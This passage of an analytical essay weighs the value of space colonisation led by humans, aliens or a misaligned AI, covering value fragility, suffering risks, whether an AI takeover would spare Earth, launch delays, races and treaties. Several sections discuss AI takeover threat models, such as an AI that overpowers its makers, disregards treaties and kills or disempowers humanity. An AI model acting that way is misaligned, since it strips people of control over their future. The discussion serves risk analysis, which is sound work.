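| All settlers miss most of the value | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | −3 |
| A misaligned wave creates suffering | 10 | −20 | 10 | 30 | 25 |

If all settlers do about equally badly, it hardly matters who goes. The misaligned wave is then slightly better than nobody going, because a guaranteed poor use of a galaxy is worth more than an even chance of a slightly better one, so keeping the AI at home would do harm. But if the wave creates suffering, stopping it is worthwhile even if the galaxies stay empty forever. If we are alone, p is zero and the losses in the last column become 0, −8 and 20.

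H could also be negative. If human settlements contained so much suffering that H was −5, a misaligned wave that made only paperclips would be better.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has published his own odds for outcomes like these. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), he sorts futures into bins. A "strong utopia" achieves at least 95 per cent of the potential value, and a "weak utopia" is at least as good as filling the region with flourishing civilisations of ordinary humans. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. "Meh" futures are worse than that but no worse than emptiness, and dystopias are worse than emptiness. Converted to percentages, his odds are:

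| Who controls the region | Utopia, strong or weak | Pretty good | Meh | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | ~100% | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Aliens with aligned superintelligence | 2% | 43% | 49% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI from Earth | ~0 | ~0 | ~100% | ~0 |

Soares calls these numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. The near-certainty for humans also follows largely from his assumption that people have solved every problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. His estimate for humans does not cover a wave led by a dictator or a fanatical sect.

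Even given his odds, the value of A is very uncertain, because it depends on how much a "pretty good" future is worth. Suppose that, on the scale of 100, a "pretty good" future is worth 1, a weak utopia 10, a dystopia −1 and "meh" zero. A then averages about 1.6. If the first three are instead worth 50, 75 and −50, A averages about 21. The lower figure better fits Soares's view that alien control would lose orders of magnitude of value.

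### Would a misaligned wave be worth anything?

The best-known case for putting M at almost nothing is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals come in detail from human morals, because human values have many parts and losing just one of them can ruin everything.

He imagines a mind that shares nearly all our values but lacks boredom. It finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about whether they match reality, so it feels it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

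Whether value is fragile in this way depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a good future needs ten ingredients, each of which can be present to any degree from 0 to 1. If the future's value is their average, losing boredom costs a tenth of it. If its value is their product,

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀,

losing boredom costs all of it. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive for a few ingredients, such as consciousness. They don't show that every part of human morality works like this, and he says himself that only some losses would be total.

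People who think it parochial to judge the future by human values may have in mind strange civilisations whose members find their own goals deeply interesting. Yudkowsky would welcome such civilisations too, but he replies that wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and that an AI that wants paperclips will not produce one by accident. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, is less willing to put human values first. He suggests that other powerful beings may have norms that bear on how we should build AI, and that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be both objectionable and unwise. Yudkowsky's reply counts against the view that any goals would do, but it leaves open how closely an agent's goals must match ours before we should be glad to see it flourish.

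The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks this is one of the most important open questions in moral philosophy. In one of his examples, a simulation of Earth is rerun until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, which then gets control of the real world. Nobody would have designed its members to want what we want, but they would have come from a process much like the one that made us. Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that the value of AIs flourishing on their own terms might make up for about a quarter of what we would lose by building unaligned AI. If people would have achieved 80, M would then be 20 instead of 0.

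Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences, so M could be low even if there were a huge number of conscious AIs. If an AI wants as many machines of some kind as possible, and the machines happen to be conscious, most of the galaxy's potential is still lost because nobody is trying to make their lives go well.

Soares doubts that the AIs would be conscious. He thinks that human consciousness came from accidents of our evolution, and he is about 90 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of independently built superintelligences would be conscious. To show that power doesn't require experience, he describes a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe until it gets a chosen result. It could fill space with paperclips without thinking anything. The example shows that an unconscious optimiser is possible in principle, but no one can build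 that machine, and it provides very little evidence about whether the AIs people do build will be conscious.

Soares expects even aliens to do better than a misaligned AI, because their goals would have evolved under pressures like those that shaped ours. AI developers instead reward a system for doing well at tasks they chose, but they also train it to imitate people and to behave kindly towards them, which could make it more like us than an alien would be. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly complains that many people judge unaligned AI by the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser and assume its preferences would be alien or random. Since a stereotype isn't evidence, M should be a wide range rather than zero. However, similarity to us makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. An agent with a distorted version of human concerns might have some reason to torment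 minds, whereas an agent that cares nothing about them would not.

### Could it be worse than an empty galaxy?

An agent that is indifferent to minds can still cause suffering. Animals probably evolved pain because it guides their behaviour, which suggests that pain may be one of the simplest ways to do so. An AI that needed vast numbers of workers could build them to feel pain for the same reason, and it would have no motive to look for a less painful design unless that also used fewer resources. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has long warned that colonising space could multiply suffering whoever does it, through simulated minds, programs that suffer and the spread of wild animals.

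How likely this is depends partly on what it takes to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably run huge numbers of them, but if suffering requires a particular kind of model of oneself, the AI might run hardly any programs that suffer.

How bad it would be depends on how much suffering weighs against happiness. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, reports a tentative estimate that suffering and other bad things deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. Suppose the weight is w, and settlers use a share s of their resources in ways that create suffering and the rest to create equally intense happiness. The total is negative if

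s > 1/(1 + w),

which is 20 per cent for a weight of 4 and 9 per cent for a weight of 10.

A wave that creates no happiness has nothing to offset even a little suffering. If it used 0.1 per cent of its resources in ways that created suffering, M would be between −0.4 and −1. For M to be −20, as in the table, it would have to use 2 to 5 per cent that way. So it is easy to imagine M being slightly below zero, but M would be far below zero only if suffering were a regular part of how the agent does things.

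Torres (2018), in an article for Nautilus, describes how settlements could cause suffering by fighting wars that nobody meant to start. As people spread to different planets, evolution and technology would turn them into different species with their own cultures and ideologies. They would find it hard to understand one another, or even to tell whether the others were conscious. Each settlement would build weapons in case its neighbours attacked, and the neighbours would see the weapons as a threat and build more. International relations scholars call this spiral the security dilemma.

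On Earth, a government can end such a spiral by policing everybody. Torres thinks distance rules this out in space. A call for help from Gliese 581, for instance, would take 20.4 years to reach Earth. Threatening to retaliate would not work well either, because with billions of species nearby, a victim might not know which one had attacked it.

In a published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković argues that aggression and territoriality are products of natural selection, and that minds which can copy themselves freely would lose them. He also argues that Torres lumps together very different kinds of colonisation. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours, and delays between nearby stars are no worse than those ancient empires coped with, so only settlements thousands of light-years apart would face the delays Torres's argument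 requires. Ćirković adds that Torres counts the suffering in space but not the happiness, and that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and elsewhere if nobody leaves.

Ćirković is right about the distances, and the defender's advantages described earlier also make constant war between galaxies less likely. But he is too confident that competition will disappear. Minds that copy themselves can compete for unclaimed territory as fiercely as animals do, and Hanson's model doesn't depend on biological instincts. Ćirković himself relies on competition elsewhere in the reply, where he argues that silly goals would die out because an agent that wants spaceships would defeat one that wants paperclips. That argument isn't reassuring, because a universe full of spaceships that nobody enjoys has as little value as one full of paperclips.

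Torres's argument is mainly a reason to lower H rather than M, because it is about the descendants of ordinary human colonists, not exact copies of an AI.

### How good would a human-led wave be?

Most versions of the worry assume that human-led colonisation would be at least good. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives this century, it will probably fall far short of what it could achieve. He puts the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century at above 80 per cent. If we do avoid it, he expects a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

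Take 80 and 10 per cent exactly. Removing every risk of extinction and AI takeover would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 per cent, which comes to 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 90 per cent of that value with a probability of 80 per cent, or 72 per cent. That is 36 times as much. With S for the chance of survival and F for the value of the future that follows, the ratio is

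S(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − S)F].

If S is 95 per cent and F is 5 per cent, the ratio rises to 361. These figures compare the size of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve. MacAskill thinks that improving the surviving futures is probably harder, and concludes only that the two problems deserve roughly similar priority.

This problem is worse if value is fragile. If value is the product of ten ingredients and people get each one 80 per cent right, they achieve only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the possible value. So anyone who thinks an AI's small mistakes would ruin everything has to explain why small human mistakes wouldn't. A common answer is that people can notice their mistakes and want to correct them. That is plausible if a society keeps debating how to live, but not if its rulers have made their opinions permanent.

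Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against assuming that a small target is hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. People might aim for the best future in the same way, and those who care most about it might also trade with people who want other things. The value of H therefore depends on whether anybody is trying to find out what would be best and has the power to act on the answer.

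Soares is more hopeful about ordinary people than MacAskill is. If humans never build superintelligence and aliens never overpower them, he puts the chance of a strong or weak utopia at 82 per cent. But the two views may be closer than they look, because most of that 82 per cent is weak utopia, which could be wonderful by today's standards and still be worth only a few per cent of the best feasible future.

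A human-led wave of probes could follow its instructions perfectly and still be bad for the AIs carrying them out. If each probe needs an AI to run it, the wave could depend on more artificial minds than there have ever been people, and some of them might be able to suffer. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening us without mistreating them.

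An H of 10 could mean that every human-led future is mediocre, or that one in ten is superb and the rest are worthless. The average loss to a misaligned wave is the same in both cases. But in the second case, most of the value of keeping people in control comes from the chance that they will choose well, so it also matters which people lead the wave and how they make decisions.

### Would sparing Earth make much difference?

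A misaligned AI might take the galaxies but leave people alive on Earth. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output, so an AI with a complete Dyson swarm could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of one star's power. It would probably lose more from delay. If working around the people on Earth held up its launch by a year, the AI would lose about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies, by Ord's figures. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for our survival could therefore spare us.

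Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence has no reason to leave Earth its sunlight just because that is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's roughly $170 billion is $77.18, but he won't send you that much just because you ask. The comparison leaves out that rich people often give away far more than a billionth of their wealth to somebody.

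Christiano bases his case on that sort of generosity. People devote well over a millionth of their resources to creatures too weak to demand anything. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, and they have this trait, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will have a million times less of it. He also argues that such slight kindness takes so few resources that training would hardly select against it, and that an AI with many different preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also thinks an AI might well keep people alive because doing so would take so few resources. Neither finds this reassuring, and Christiano gives about even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

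Yudkowsky grants in *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast transcript, that a tiny amount of care from an AI would be enough to save us. But he thinks getting an AI to care a little is as hard as getting it to care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only one per cent of the time still needs all of Windows 11. Christiano can answer that nobody designed human kindness either, yet it evolved.

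Soares adds that there are many ways to care about weaker beings, most of which might not help us. An AI could grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived, or it could change us into something it liked better. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would do much the same, and would probably teach it about friendship rather than give it whatever it wanted. This argument is a good reason to doubt that people would be well off under such an AI, but a weaker reason to expect that it would kill everyone.

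An AI with no kindness at all would have a small reason to destroy life on Earth, because burning it would release energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls a calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on that area. A complete Dyson swarm would collect ten days of Earth's sunlight in less than a thousandth of a second, so the gain matters only before the AI has built much in space, when people could also still interfere with it.

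Nobody can settle this with only one example of an intelligent species. Christiano seems right that we aren't justified in being nearly certain of extinction, but that doesn't come close to showing that we would be safe.

Even if humanity survived, it could lose nearly all of the cosmic endowment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such a future, in which the small share left to people limits how long they and their civilisation can last. The size of that share would matter a great deal to them. About 6 × 10²⁰ stars are within reach, so an AI that gave people a trillionth of them would leave them 600 million stars. That would be immense wealth compared with what anyone has now, though still almost a total loss compared with what people could have had.

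### Does value grow with size?

On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist miss nothing, so a misaligned wave harms the people alive when it starts, by killing or impoverishing them, but not the people it prevents from existing. Sparing Earth would then prevent most of the loss, instead of almost none of it.

Many people who hold such views still think that creating a wretched life is bad, even though failing to create a happy one is not. On this view, no settlement in the table above has positive value unless it benefits people who already exist. Every wave that creates some suffering, including a human-led one, is worse than an empty galaxy.

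Another objection accepts that new happy lives are good but denies that a million galaxies full of them are a million times better than one. Suppose the value of settling n galaxies well is

v(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k),

which rises towards 1 but never gets there. The number k sets how quickly further galaxies stop mattering. If k is a million, a million galaxies achieve 63 per cent of the possible value and ten million achieve more than 99.99 per cent. People who got only ten million of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies would lose 99.95 per cent of the territory but almost none of the value.

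Diminishing value greatly reduces the harm of arriving second as long as something substantial remains, but it doesn't reduce the harm of losing everything. If k were a million, people confined to one galaxy would have only a millionth of the possible value. Confinement to the solar system would be a modest loss only if k were as small as a star or two.

The formula can also apply to the whole universe, not just our part of it. If happy civilisations already fill many distant galaxies, total value may be close to its ceiling whatever happens here, and even losing our whole region would then matter little. Additional suffering may not matter less in the same way. Few people think the millionth torture victim matters less than the first, and if each victim matters equally, preventing bad settlement matters more than achieving good settlement.

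Thorstad questions whether a human future would last long enough to be worth so much. A simple model shows the force of his doubt. Suppose that each century is worth v and that humanity has a constant chance r of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future is only 4v, where v is the value of one century. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to v/r, where r is the risk per century. The gain is exactly v whatever r is, so in this model removing the risk is worth one more century, not billions of years.

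Settling space would make later centuries more valuable, but only if people survived to do it. If a civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each century, it will last about 100,000 years on average, barely enough time for light to cross the Milky Way. For it to last the 2.5 million years that light takes to reach Andromeda, that chance would have to be about 1 in 25,000. The long future can therefore be worth an astronomical amount only if the risk falls sharply after a dangerous period, and Thorstad considers such a fall unlikely.

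*Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that settling space could reduce the risk. Most settlements might remain vulnerable, but some would cut off contact with everyone else, and only a few would have to survive. If ten settlements each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten failed would be one in ten billion. But a 1 per cent chance of one disaster that killed them all would raise this to about 1 per cent, and adding settlements would not reduce that 1 per cent. A hostile AI could cause such a disaster. One commenter on the post points out that an AI able to wipe out everyone on Earth could probably also destroy a more fragile colony on Pluto, which today's spacecraft can reach in about ten years.

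The post also notes that Thorstad sets aside the effects of AI. These could matter a great deal, because the error-corrected copies described earlier might keep a civilisation stable for far longer than any human institution has lasted. Anyone who fears that a misaligned wave will hold its galaxies for billions of years cannot consistently rule out that a human-led wave using the same methods could last as long. If Thorstad's doubt applies to every kind of civilisation, a misaligned wave would probably die out too, leaving others whatever it had not used up.

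## Would delaying the first launch be worth the cost, and could a delay hold?

If nobody can undo a bad first wave of colonisation, it may be better to launch later, with better goals or safer machines. But while people wait, stars burn through their fuel and galaxies drift out of reach. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom bases his case for putting safety before speed on a calculation of how much a delay loses.

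He started from an estimate that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds, and the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even if all people had to be biological, the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

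Despite these numbers, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that galaxies could support, because galaxies last for billions of years, while a failure to colonise would lose all of them. If the resources last a billion years, waiting ten million years loses 1 per cent of the total, about as much as an extra percentage point of risk of failure. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

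### What does a year of waiting lose?

Bostrom's conclusion depends on how fast the future loses value while people wait. If each year of waiting loses a share λ of that value, a delay that improves the expected outcome by a small share x is worthwhile as long as it is shorter than about

d = x/λ.

For an improvement of 1 per cent, different views about what waiting loses give very different answers:

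| What each year of waiting loses | Share lost per year | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies that go out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| One year out of a billion, as in Bostrom's argument | 1 in a billion | 10 million years |
| The chance of surviving, with a risk of 0.1% a century | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 years |
| The chance of surviving, with a risk of 20% a century | 1 in 450 | 4.5 years |
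| People alive now, who die at today's rate | 1 in 130 | 16 months |
| Value, for someone who discounts the future by 1% a year | 1 in 100 | 1 year |

The two rows on survival show how little patience makes sense if Thorstad is right that the risk will stay high.

Bostrom discussed person-affecting views, here meaning those that count only the interests of people alive today. If none of these people could live to use the galaxies, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each of their lives. That would be an enormous loss, but comparable to those from poverty and disease. He thought, though, that there was at least a 1 per cent chance of medicine keeping some of them alive long enough to benefit from colonisation, so someone who holds such a view has to balance safety against speed.

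This is a stronger objection to slowing technology in general than to postponing launches. Researchers could cure ageing before any probes were launched, and the sun alone could supply people with two billion times the energy that reaches Earth.

### The same calculation for a misaligned wave

Bostrom compared colonisation with no colonisation. To apply his argument to a misaligned wave, let q be the chance that a wave launched now would be misaligned, and let H and M be the values per galaxy of a human-led wave and a misaligned one, on the earlier scale where the best feasible use is worth 100. On average a settled galaxy is then worth

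E = (1 − q)H + qM.

A delay that lowers q by Δ gains Δ(H − M) per galaxy, so the longest worthwhile delay is about

d = Δ(H − M)/(λE).

Suppose that q is 50 per cent, the delay lowers it by one percentage point, and waiting loses only the galaxies that go out of reach:

| H | M | E | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 40 | 100 million years |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 million years |
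| 10 | −20 | −5 | no limit |

The last row has no limit because the average settled galaxy is worse than an empty one, so it is better to let galaxies move out of reach. On those values, nobody should launch until q falls below one in three.

In the first row, a century's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered q by as little as one in a hundred million. The galaxies lost by waiting therefore hardly matter to the decision, which depends on whether waiting would lower q at all. Open debate and careful engineering during that century might lower q, but a century of dictatorship could raise it by much more than one in a hundred million.

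### What if a rival will not wait?

The calculation also assumes that whoever waits will still be first. Suppose a group's wave would have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it launched now and 90 per cent if it waited ten years. A rival's wave would have only a 40 per cent chance. If s is the chance that the rival takes advantage of the delay and gets everything, waiting is better as long as

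0.9(1 − s) + 0.4s > 0.8,

which means that s must be below 20 per cent. If the rival's wave would also have an 80 per cent chance of going well, the group should wait however likely the rival is to go first.

The pressure to race comes from each side's low opinion of the other. Two groups may both launch early if each gives itself an 80 per cent chance of producing a good outcome and its rival only 40 per cent, even if an impartial judge would give both the same odds. Better evidence about a rival's intentions could make waiting safer, even if neither side's technology changed.

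By Sandberg's reasoning about faster ships, the weaker side is the likelier to break a delay.

### When does the outcome become fixed?

A delay helps only if it comes before somebody has decided the outcome. The post on three stages of competition gives its author's subjective guess that the contest for Earth will determine about 70 per cent of the long-term future, the contest for the sun's energy about 30 per cent, and the contest for the galaxy almost nothing.

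The contest for the sun gets so much weight because a small head start can matter a great deal when industry copies itself. If industry doubles every D years, a group that starts L years before an equal rival has

2^(L/D)

times as much industry. The ratio stays the same as both grow, but the absolute gap doubles every time they do. In the post's example, the area of solar collectors grows about 80-fold in four years. A rival that noticed a $500 million project after four years would have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

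The leader could also use its energy to hold the rival back. Collectors close to the sun shade those farther out, so competitors would keep building inwards until the heat stopped them. If the rival tried to use lasers to push a probe to another star, the leader could block the beam. The author therefore expects that anyone who wanted to take the galaxy would take the sun first.

The low estimate for the third stage is only for the chance that a single actor wins control of the galaxy once several have Dyson swarms. If star systems are easy to defend, several actors could still divide the galaxies among themselves permanently, and the first launches would fix that division.

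Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that one country might win before the contest for the sun begins. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he models economies in which AI turns output into more workers, and the workers produce more output. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets bigger:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40. By the time the first has grown tenfold, to 600, the second has reached only 100. When the first reaches 6,000, the second is at about 118. A lead of three to two has become one of about fifty to one, without any fighting.

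Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, but it would have about 70 per cent if AI raised its share as dramatically as the industrial revolution raised Britain's. Copying is a more serious obstacle, because American AI companies would earn most by selling their services to factories around the world, and those factories would then have the new machines. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

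A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the essay, thinks secrecy would get easier because once AIs do all the sensitive research, no humans would know enough to leak it. On this view, even a small nation with a big enough lead could outgrow everybody, unless others attacked or embargoed it.

Whether such a lead lasts could still depend on who takes the resources in space. Davidson imagines a country that has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is ahead. Other countries would catch up once it ran out of things to invent, unless it had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources. Even if it could not, a ban on taking them would give the others time to catch up, which is a good argument for starting a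 delay well before anyone can build a starship.

If one government or AI had already taken control of Earth, it would decide whether to delay the first launch, and a treaty on launches would do little to constrain it.

### What limits have people proposed?

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes limits on taking resources from space and on settling it. These could be outright bans, rules that require many countries' approval, or informal norms, and they could cover the number of objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or anything beyond it. A modest version would add a clause to new laws and treaties, allowing travel outside the solar system only with international agreement or for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks few people would object, since most governments consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next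 few decades.

He wants these limits to be explicitly temporary. A law might lapse after 20 years unless legislators renewed it, or after computers had done a certain amount of work, since AIs might do centuries of thinking in a few years. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that.

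An expiry date makes it harder for one generation to impose its mistakes on the next, but it also makes a long delay less likely. If governments had a 90 per cent chance of renewing a 20-year ban each time it expired, the ban would have a 66 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. A renewable ban could therefore provide time to make AI safer or negotiate a division of space, but it probably wouldn't last for the very long periods that Bostrom's calculation would justify.

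Some limits could start later, for instance when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. That might be easier to agree on, because nobody would have to give up anything yet. But if industry in space then doubled every month while Earth's did not grow, it would overtake Earth's in less than seven months, so governments would have to settle in advance the rules and how to enforce them.

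*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a treaty written now could be worse than one written later with a superintelligence's help. That is a good reason not to divide the stars permanently today, but a weaker objection to a temporary ban, which would still allow the better treaty later.

### Dividing the stars in advance

MacAskill doesn't expect the world to choose delay, so he also asks how people might divide space if they went ahead. By default, whoever seizes part of space would keep it, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". To replace that rule, people would have to agree on whether everyone gets an equal share, what future generations and digital people would receive, and how much to leave untouched. They would also have to agree on what owners may do with their shares, such as whether they could create beings that suffer terribly. He has no answers to these questions,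 and he expects governments to have only a few years between realising that settlement is coming and seeing it start.

A deal should be easier to reach because there is so much to share. If people divided the roughly 6 × 10²⁰ reachable stars equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 75 billion. Discussing a deal to share the benefits of AI, MacAskill points out that a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large total is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. That is true for anyone who would be nearly as happy with 80 per cent as with everything. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would value the two options equally, and would accept the deal only to avoid wasting resources on a fight. The agents most eager to expand are therefore harder to satisfy with a share.

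As Sandberg warned, the ground rules have to be set before the launches. Control weakens long before the groups lose contact, because a recall order has to catch up with a probe and the probe has to obey it. If a government sends the order a year after a probe leaves at 0.5*c*, it arrives two years after launch. If the probe leaves at 0.99*c*, the order doesn't arrive until a century after launch, and by then the probe may have built copies of itself around a star it reached along the way.

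The probes could instead carry AIs that enforce the agreement, as in the treaties Forethought describes. This requires a reliable way to tell what an AI's goals are, which would also help prevent a misaligned wave.

### Would anyone notice a cheat?

The post on three stages describes how a group might hide a Dyson swarm. It could pose as an asteroid-mining company, turn the swarm's thin collectors edge-on to Earth, or build on the far side of the sun. The author gives this about a 20 per cent chance of working, and only for a short time. One reader replied that almost none of the necessary machinery exists, and that developing it would take a project bigger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide.

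Heat would also reveal a large swarm. Collectors that captured a millionth of the sun's output would radiate about 3,000 times as much heat as Earth does. A swarm spread around the sun could not turn every panel edge-on to every telescope.

A single launch could be much harder to spot. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-ton fission probes at 0.5*c* would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in 20 months. But a 40-gram probe travelling at 0.01*c* has only as much kinetic energy as a large power station generates in three minutes. Nobody knows how to build a replicator, or a braking rocket, that small. Even if someone did, the probe would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. A 0.5*c* ship could make the same trip in under nine, so everyone else would have about four centuries to notice the launch and get there first. Inspectors should therefore worry most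 about growing industry and large energy supplies in space, since only those make a fast wave possible.

MacAskill is fairly hopeful that rivals could hold one another to limits on growth. If one country keeps a promise to build only so many power stations a year, another can do the same, and each can respond if the other cheats. Game theorists call this an *iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In a single round, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but over many rounds both can do better by cooperating, because each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds.

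This works only if the victim is still strong enough to retaliate. If both sides could expand at the same rate, but one cheats while the other stands still, the cheat's advantage when the other finally responds is:

| Time before the other side responds | Industry doubles every year | Every six months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.06 times | 1.12 times | 2 times |
| Three months | 1.19 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |
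| One year | 2 times | 4 times | 4,096 times |

A delay agreed while industry in space is still small and growing slowly has a much better chance of holding than one agreed during an industrial explosion. If industry doubles every year, a side that takes three months to respond to a violation has lost little. If it doubles every month, the rival will have grown eightfold by then, and the side responding may not get another chance.

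For now, few organisations would have to comply with a delay. According to the venture capital firm a16z, only 14 successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, four of them American and six Chinese. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of them. All their rockets leave from Earth, where inspectors can watch them. Once factories in space can build more factories, controlling launch sites won't be enough.

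A delay has other weaknesses that inspections cannot fix. An AI that has overpowered its makers has no reason to respect their treaty, so a launch ban would protect against it mainly by keeping solar collectors and launchers out of its reach. An authority powerful enough to stop every launch for centuries might also never give up its power, which is the kind of permanent outcome the delay was supposed to prevent. The post's author acknowledges that a world government set up to prevent interstellar travel could be extremely stable and let civilisation stagnate.

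### What does the law allow today?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. This clearly bars a country from annexing Mars, but it is much less clear whether it bars a company from mining an asteroid and selling the metal. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 gives US citizens the right to own and sell the resources they extract in space, but states that this is not a claim of sovereignty.

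The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles led by the United States, also state that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. Malta and Ireland joined in May 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 66. China, home to six of the 14 organisations with regular launches, has not signed. The accords are therefore spreading a permissive reading of the treaty without binding either of the two main competitors.

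An earlier treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, came closer to what MacAskill proposes. It covers the Moon and every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth, and it commits its parties to setting up an international regime to govern the exploitation of their resources when that is about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China never ratified it.

No law specifically forbids a Dyson swarm, and probes already collect sunlight in orbit around the sun without anyone objecting. A lawyer could argue that leaving no sunlight for others amounts to appropriation by use, but no court has ruled on a similar case. Forethought recommends settling such questions while the stakes are small, because rules about mining one asteroid could later apply to the whole asteroid belt.

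Industry is already expanding in space. *AI+ Space*, an article from the American technology and security think tank SCSP, reports that the number of satellites grew from 1,500 in 2019 to over 13,000 in 2025. The number doubled about every two years. Two start-ups, Karman+ and AstroForge, have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, and Google's Project Suncatcher aims to put solar-powered AI computing in orbit. None of this is close to a self-replicating factory, but these companies will soon have profits to protect, and they are likely to resist limits that would have cost them nothing a few years earlier.

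Even a much stricter treaty might not restrain a determined country for long. The Outer Space Treaty lets any party leave with one year's notice. That is enough time to organise a response if industry in space doubles every two years, but if it doubles every month, a country's space industry could grow about 4,000-fold before its withdrawal took effect.
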